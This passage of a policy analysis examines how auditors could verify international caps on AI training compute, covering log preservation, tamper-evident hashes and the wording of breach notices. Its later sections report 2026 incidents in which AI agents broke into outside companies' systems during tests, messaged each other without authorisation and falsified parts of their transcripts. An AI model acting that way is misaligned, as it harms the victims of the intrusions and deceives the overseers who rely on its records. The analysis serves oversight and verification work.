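Better evidence would narrow the range. With the same best estimate, an error below about 17% would put the whole range above the cap. The 6% error that Dean and Larsen hope for in compute audits would give a range of 1.13 to 1.27 × 10^26.

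### What each kind of evidence can settle

Power records can test some explanations better than others. If the company replies that its chips sat idle for 13 of the 40 days, the meter readings would support or contradict this, because an idle cluster uses much less electricity. The readings would help much less if the company replies that the chips were busy but inefficient. Scher and Thiergart expect that a chip's work will be difficult to identify from its power consumption when a state is trying to disguise it. Temporary access to the code would help, because investigators could measure the power use of known workloads and compare it with the records.

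Genuine logs of the run's speed would establish its utilisation. A chip count would show whether any machines were missing from the logs, and staff could explain ambiguous job labels.

A foreign government would know far less than this auditor. Harack, Trager and colleagues find in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states can observe the broad shape of each other's investment in chips and power, but can't reliably learn what the chips are computing. Without the host country's cooperation, nobody could tell a run of 0.8 × 10^26 from one of 1.2 × 10^26. Harack and colleagues consider rules on data-centre computation unverifiable today, but think five years of serious effort could change that.

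### What early notice secures, and what it risks

An early notice can stop a run in progress. At 35% utilisation, the cluster in the example performs about 3 × 10^24 operations a day. If the auditor had become suspicious when the run stood at 8 × 10^25 operations, the run would have been about a week from the cap. A notice within three days could have prevented the breach.

Once the run has finished, a prompt report mainly helps preserve evidence. The company can turn off automatic log deletion and keep the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Investigators can also interview staff before they leave or agree on a story.

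But a guilty company could use the warning to destroy or rewrite its records. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya) describes a way to make this harder. Devices on the data centre's network would record the traffic between machines and compute a hash of each record, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the record. The company would keep the records, and an outside verifier would hold only the hashes. If a suspicion arose, the verifier could demand a random sample of records and check each one against its hash. The company could still delete records, but it couldn't secretly replace them, and it would have to explain any that were missing.

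In the example, if the auditor's best estimate is right, a third of the run's compute was undeclared. If the devices had recorded the whole run, a random sample of ten records, chosen in proportion to their compute, would have a 98% chance of including some of the undeclared work. Cankaya presents the design as a working draft. The design can't detect work on machines without devices attached.

Until a system like this exists, an auditor should gather what it can from electricity suppliers and cloud providers before contacting the company.

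The notice might also reveal how the auditor detected the suspected breach. A letter asking about electricity use between 14 and 27 March would show the company which meter's readings had raised suspicion. A request for several months of records from every cluster would hide the source better but would create more work for an honest company.

False alarms are likely even if the method is good. If an inspectorate checks 40 honest runs a year and each has a 5% chance of looking too large, it has an 87% chance of at least one false alarm. Cankaya warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if the verifier treated every technical fault as a deliberate violation. But a party that knows it can blame any anomaly on a malfunction has less reason to comply. The inspectorate should therefore keep an early notice confidential and ask the company for an explanation, with a deadline for answering.

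### What delay secures, and what it risks

An auditor who waits can improve the estimate, protect an informant and see whether the company does the same thing again. Waiting also gives the company time to find an honest mistake.

Meanwhile, the cluster could perform another 9 × 10^25 operations in 30 days, or about 3.6 × 10^26 in 120 days, enough for three and a half runs at the cap. The disputed model might also be out of date by then. According to The Indian Express, METR found that Anthropic had completed training runs for three internal models in July, August to September, and September to October 2026. If the July model had been under investigation, a report 120 days later would have appeared after the company had trained two more.

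Delay is even more dangerous because models can be copied. A company that agrees within three days to delete a model may have only a handful of copies to find. After four months, the model may be running in several data centres, and its outputs may have helped train its successor.

### Day 3, day 30 and day 120

Suppose the run in the example has finished, the auditor makes the first estimate on day 0, and the cluster deletes detailed logs after 30 days.

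On day 3, the auditor sends a confidential notice to the company and the inspectorate. In it, the auditor gives the two figures, asks the company to preserve its records and makes no accusation. Three days is enough for a message this short, and is also the deadline New York will set for reporting safety incidents.

By day 30, the auditor has the company's reply and can write a fuller report for the inspectorate. If the logs show 27% utilisation, the run took about 0.92 × 10^26 operations, so the company kept to the cap but filed a wrong declaration. At 32%, it took about 1.09 × 10^26, which is a breach. Without the notice on day 3, the logs needed to tell which happened would already be disappearing.

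By day 120, the inspectorate can publish a conclusion but can investigate little further. Bills, purchase records and anything the company preserved are still available, but staff remember less, and nobody can be sure of finding every copy of the model.

| | Day 3: confidential notice | Day 30: fuller report | Day 120: publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | Company and inspectorate | Inspectorate, then member governments | Public |
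| What investigators can still check | Logs, checkpoints, power use, chips in place, fresh memories | Preserved logs and checkpoints, bills, interviews | Preserved records, bills, chip purchases |
| What they may have lost | Very little, unless the company destroys it | Any logs that nobody asked the company to keep | Unpreserved logs, reliable memories, control over copies |
| Main risk | Warning a guilty company | A leak before the facts are settled | Other parties feel deceived |

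A delay of 120 days is too long if other governments hear nothing in the meantime. The inspectorate could tell them on day 30 that it is investigating a discrepancy, and leave the company's name out of any public statement until it reaches a conclusion. If the company refuses to preserve its logs or keeps training the model, the inspectorate should go public much sooner. A refusal is also easier to prove than the size of a run, as the New START case showed.

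### Checking without taking trade secrets

In this example, a follow-up check only has to establish whether the run exceeded 10^26 FLOP. Investigators can do that without publishing the model's design, data or training method.

Scher and Thiergart describe how investigators could re-run part of the declared work. They would start from a checkpoint, repeat the training steps on the data that followed it, and see whether they arrived at the next checkpoint. A match would confirm that the logged work was real, and investigators could count the operations during the re-run. Re-running a thousandth of the training run in the example would take 1,000 H100s about four days. The re-run would need a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak, which Scher and Thiergart call a "tall order". Harack and colleagues also propose a shared data centre for confidential checks.

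Under Cankaya's proposal, the company's data would stay inside its own facility. A computer cut off from all networks would examine the records and release only one of the answers both sides had agreed to allow, such as "above the cap" or "below the cap". The verifier could trust that answer only if inspectors checked the equipment and the two sides compared results from separately made machines.

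Both schemes are still proposals, so a check today would rely on human reviewers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows one way to do this. METR had the right to disclose whether any finding depended heavily on material Anthropic had redacted. An auditor with the same terms could announce that a run had exceeded the cap and that the proof was in redacted logs.

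Readers would then have to trust the auditor. METR acknowledged this drawback in its heavily redacted November study of Anthropic. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, on uncutnews.ch, reposts the study's summary in German. A rival government would probably not accept such a finding unless its own experts had also seen the evidence.

### "Discrepancy", "possible breach" and "evasion"

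Each word commits the speaker to a different claim, and needs different evidence.

| Wording | What the speaker claims | Evidence needed | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Discrepancy" | Two figures differ by more than the expected error | Both figures and how each was calculated | Justified on day 3, narrowly |
| "Possible breach" | The run may have exceeded the limit | An estimate of the run's size, its margin of error and the counting rule | Justified in confidence on day 3, but risky in public |
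| "Breach" | The run exceeded the limit | A range entirely above the cap, or reliable logs | Justified if the logs show 32% |
| "Evasion" | Someone deliberately got round the limit or the duty to declare | Altered records, false labels, messages or testimony | Not justified by any estimate of size alone |

"Discrepancy" is the safest word for a first notice because it leaves open whether the company or the auditor made the mistake. But a company can leave a discrepancy unexplained for months. An agreement could prevent this by requiring a reply within, say, two weeks. If no explanation came by then, the inspectorate would call it an "unexplained discrepancy" and inform the other parties.

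A newspaper headline may drop the first word of "possible breach", so anyone using the phrase publicly should give the range as well as the best estimate. "We estimate 1.2 × 10^26" sounds like proof of a breach on its own, but adding "between 0.84 and 1.56 × 10^26" makes the doubt obvious.

An accusation of evasion needs evidence about what people knew, even if the compute used was far over the agreed limit. The accuser also has to work out who was responsible, since an engineer might have mislabelled jobs without the directors' knowledge.

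Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on a series of steps for deciding whether a suspected breach was a technical error or malicious, but does not specify the steps. The agreement could also set the word to be used at each step, so that nobody has to choose one under political pressure, as ElBaradei had to when he reported Iran's "breaches".

### How four AI companies disclosed their incidents in 2026

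No company has yet had to disclose that it broke a cap on training. The closest precedent is from 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. These were unplanned safety incidents rather than evasion of an agreement, so the companies had less reason to hide them than a company that had cheated on purpose.

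| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | Hugging Face breach, 11–13 July | Four incidents, the earliest in January | Date not given in its first statement | Three intrusions in May |
| Company learned of it | 20 July | 24 July; the fourth in August | Probably late July | Late July |
| Publication | 21 July | 30 July; the fourth on 9 September | 5 August | 18 September |
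| Early wording | "Unprecedented cyber incident" | Closer to an "operational failure" | "Misconfiguration" by its testing firm | The model "acted appropriately" |
| Outside evidence | The victim's own report and an independent review | A published transcript; METR agreed to investigate | A statement from the testing firm | A statement from the testing firm |

OpenAI published quickly once it knew what had happened, but it had missed several warnings. It acknowledged in its technical report that one of its teams had seen unauthorised internet access and messages between agents in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July the company took a compromised system offline, but it resumed cybersecurity tests two days later. The agents reached Hugging Face's systems that same week. By treating each sign as a technical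 problem, OpenAI avoided a false alarm but allowed a much larger incident.

OpenAI and Hugging Face then solved the case within a day by contacting each other privately. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords or similar credentials among files it had preserved, and told Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its own investigation, and had seen the name of an OpenAI server in its records. Neither company could have made the connection so quickly alone. An auditor and a cloud provider could compare records of a suspicious training run in the same way.

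OpenAI's public disclosure led Anthropic to find its first three incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic began reviewing its records two days after OpenAI's announcement, found the incidents the next day, and notified the testing firm, Irregular, and the affected organisations three days later. The two organisations it could reach had noticed nothing. This is good evidence for disclosing early how a failure happened. If an auditor discovered a new way to hide training compute, it could warn other auditors about the method before naming the company that used it.

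Meta and Google published less, and only after journalists had become involved. *The Information* first reported the incident at Meta, which then confirmed it (Fortune, 2026). *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) reports that Meta blamed a "misconfiguration by Irregular". Two days later, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester still had to ask Meta when it had detected the intrusion, when it had told the victim and whether it had informed any federal agency (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026). Outsiders need these details to check an account like this. Irregular backed Meta's explanation, but its support was hardly independent because the mistake was its own.

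Irregular told Google about its three incidents in late July. Google informed the affected companies and federal authorities but did not tell the public until *The Wall Street Journal* asked in September, according to Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026). Google argued that disclosure was unnecessary because the model had done no damage and had stopped when it realised its mistake. That may be true, but Google named neither the victims nor the version of Gemini, so outsiders could not check its account. The people who most needed a warning received one. Google's seven weeks of silence mainly hurt its credibility, because its reassurances came only after a newspaper had found the story.

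### The first explanations changed

The basic facts OpenAI and Anthropic published in July mostly held up, but their accounts of scale and cause did not. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called its findings preliminary and described models "hyperfocused" on passing a test. On 26 August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The outside review published that day found that roughly 700 agents had taken part in the attack. People had previously believed that one or two took part, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

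Anthropic had to openly correct its July claim that its models had believed they were in a simulation. In September it wrote that "we should have avoided making such strong claims" about what Claude believed, and concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had also missed an incident. Staff found it in August while gathering material for METR, and the company then searched about 481 million transcripts without finding anything else as serious.

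Both companies took five to seven weeks after discovery to produce a better explanation, even though they controlled all the evidence and wanted an answer. An inspectorate facing an uncooperative company would probably need longer. It could reasonably report a discrepancy on day 3, but accusing the company of evasion on day 30 would usually be premature.

METR's researchers could confirm a good deal at OpenAI, but their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact anything not yet public. OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, the second time with fuller data after they had pointed out gaps. They did not see OpenAI's own report before publication, so they could not check it. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of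 the transcripts they evaluated. Investigators of a training run should therefore compare logs with other evidence even when they trust the company's staff.

METR's researchers worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They acknowledged that this affected some decisions about drafting and redactions, but stood by their conclusions. An inspectorate with a legal right of entry would have less reason to soften its language.

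Even a cooperative company can have trouble accounting for every copy of a model. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that all work with the model family involved was shut down, but six days later they found another copy still running.

Anthropic's temporary pause in some training is closer to a pacing commitment than the break-ins are. The company revealed on 31 August that it had stopped some higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks, and by then most of the work had resumed (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). Outsiders therefore could not check the pause while it was happening. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI but called for "predictable, verifiable pacing" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). To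 make a pause verifiable, a company would have to announce it at the start and let an auditor monitor the chips until it ended.
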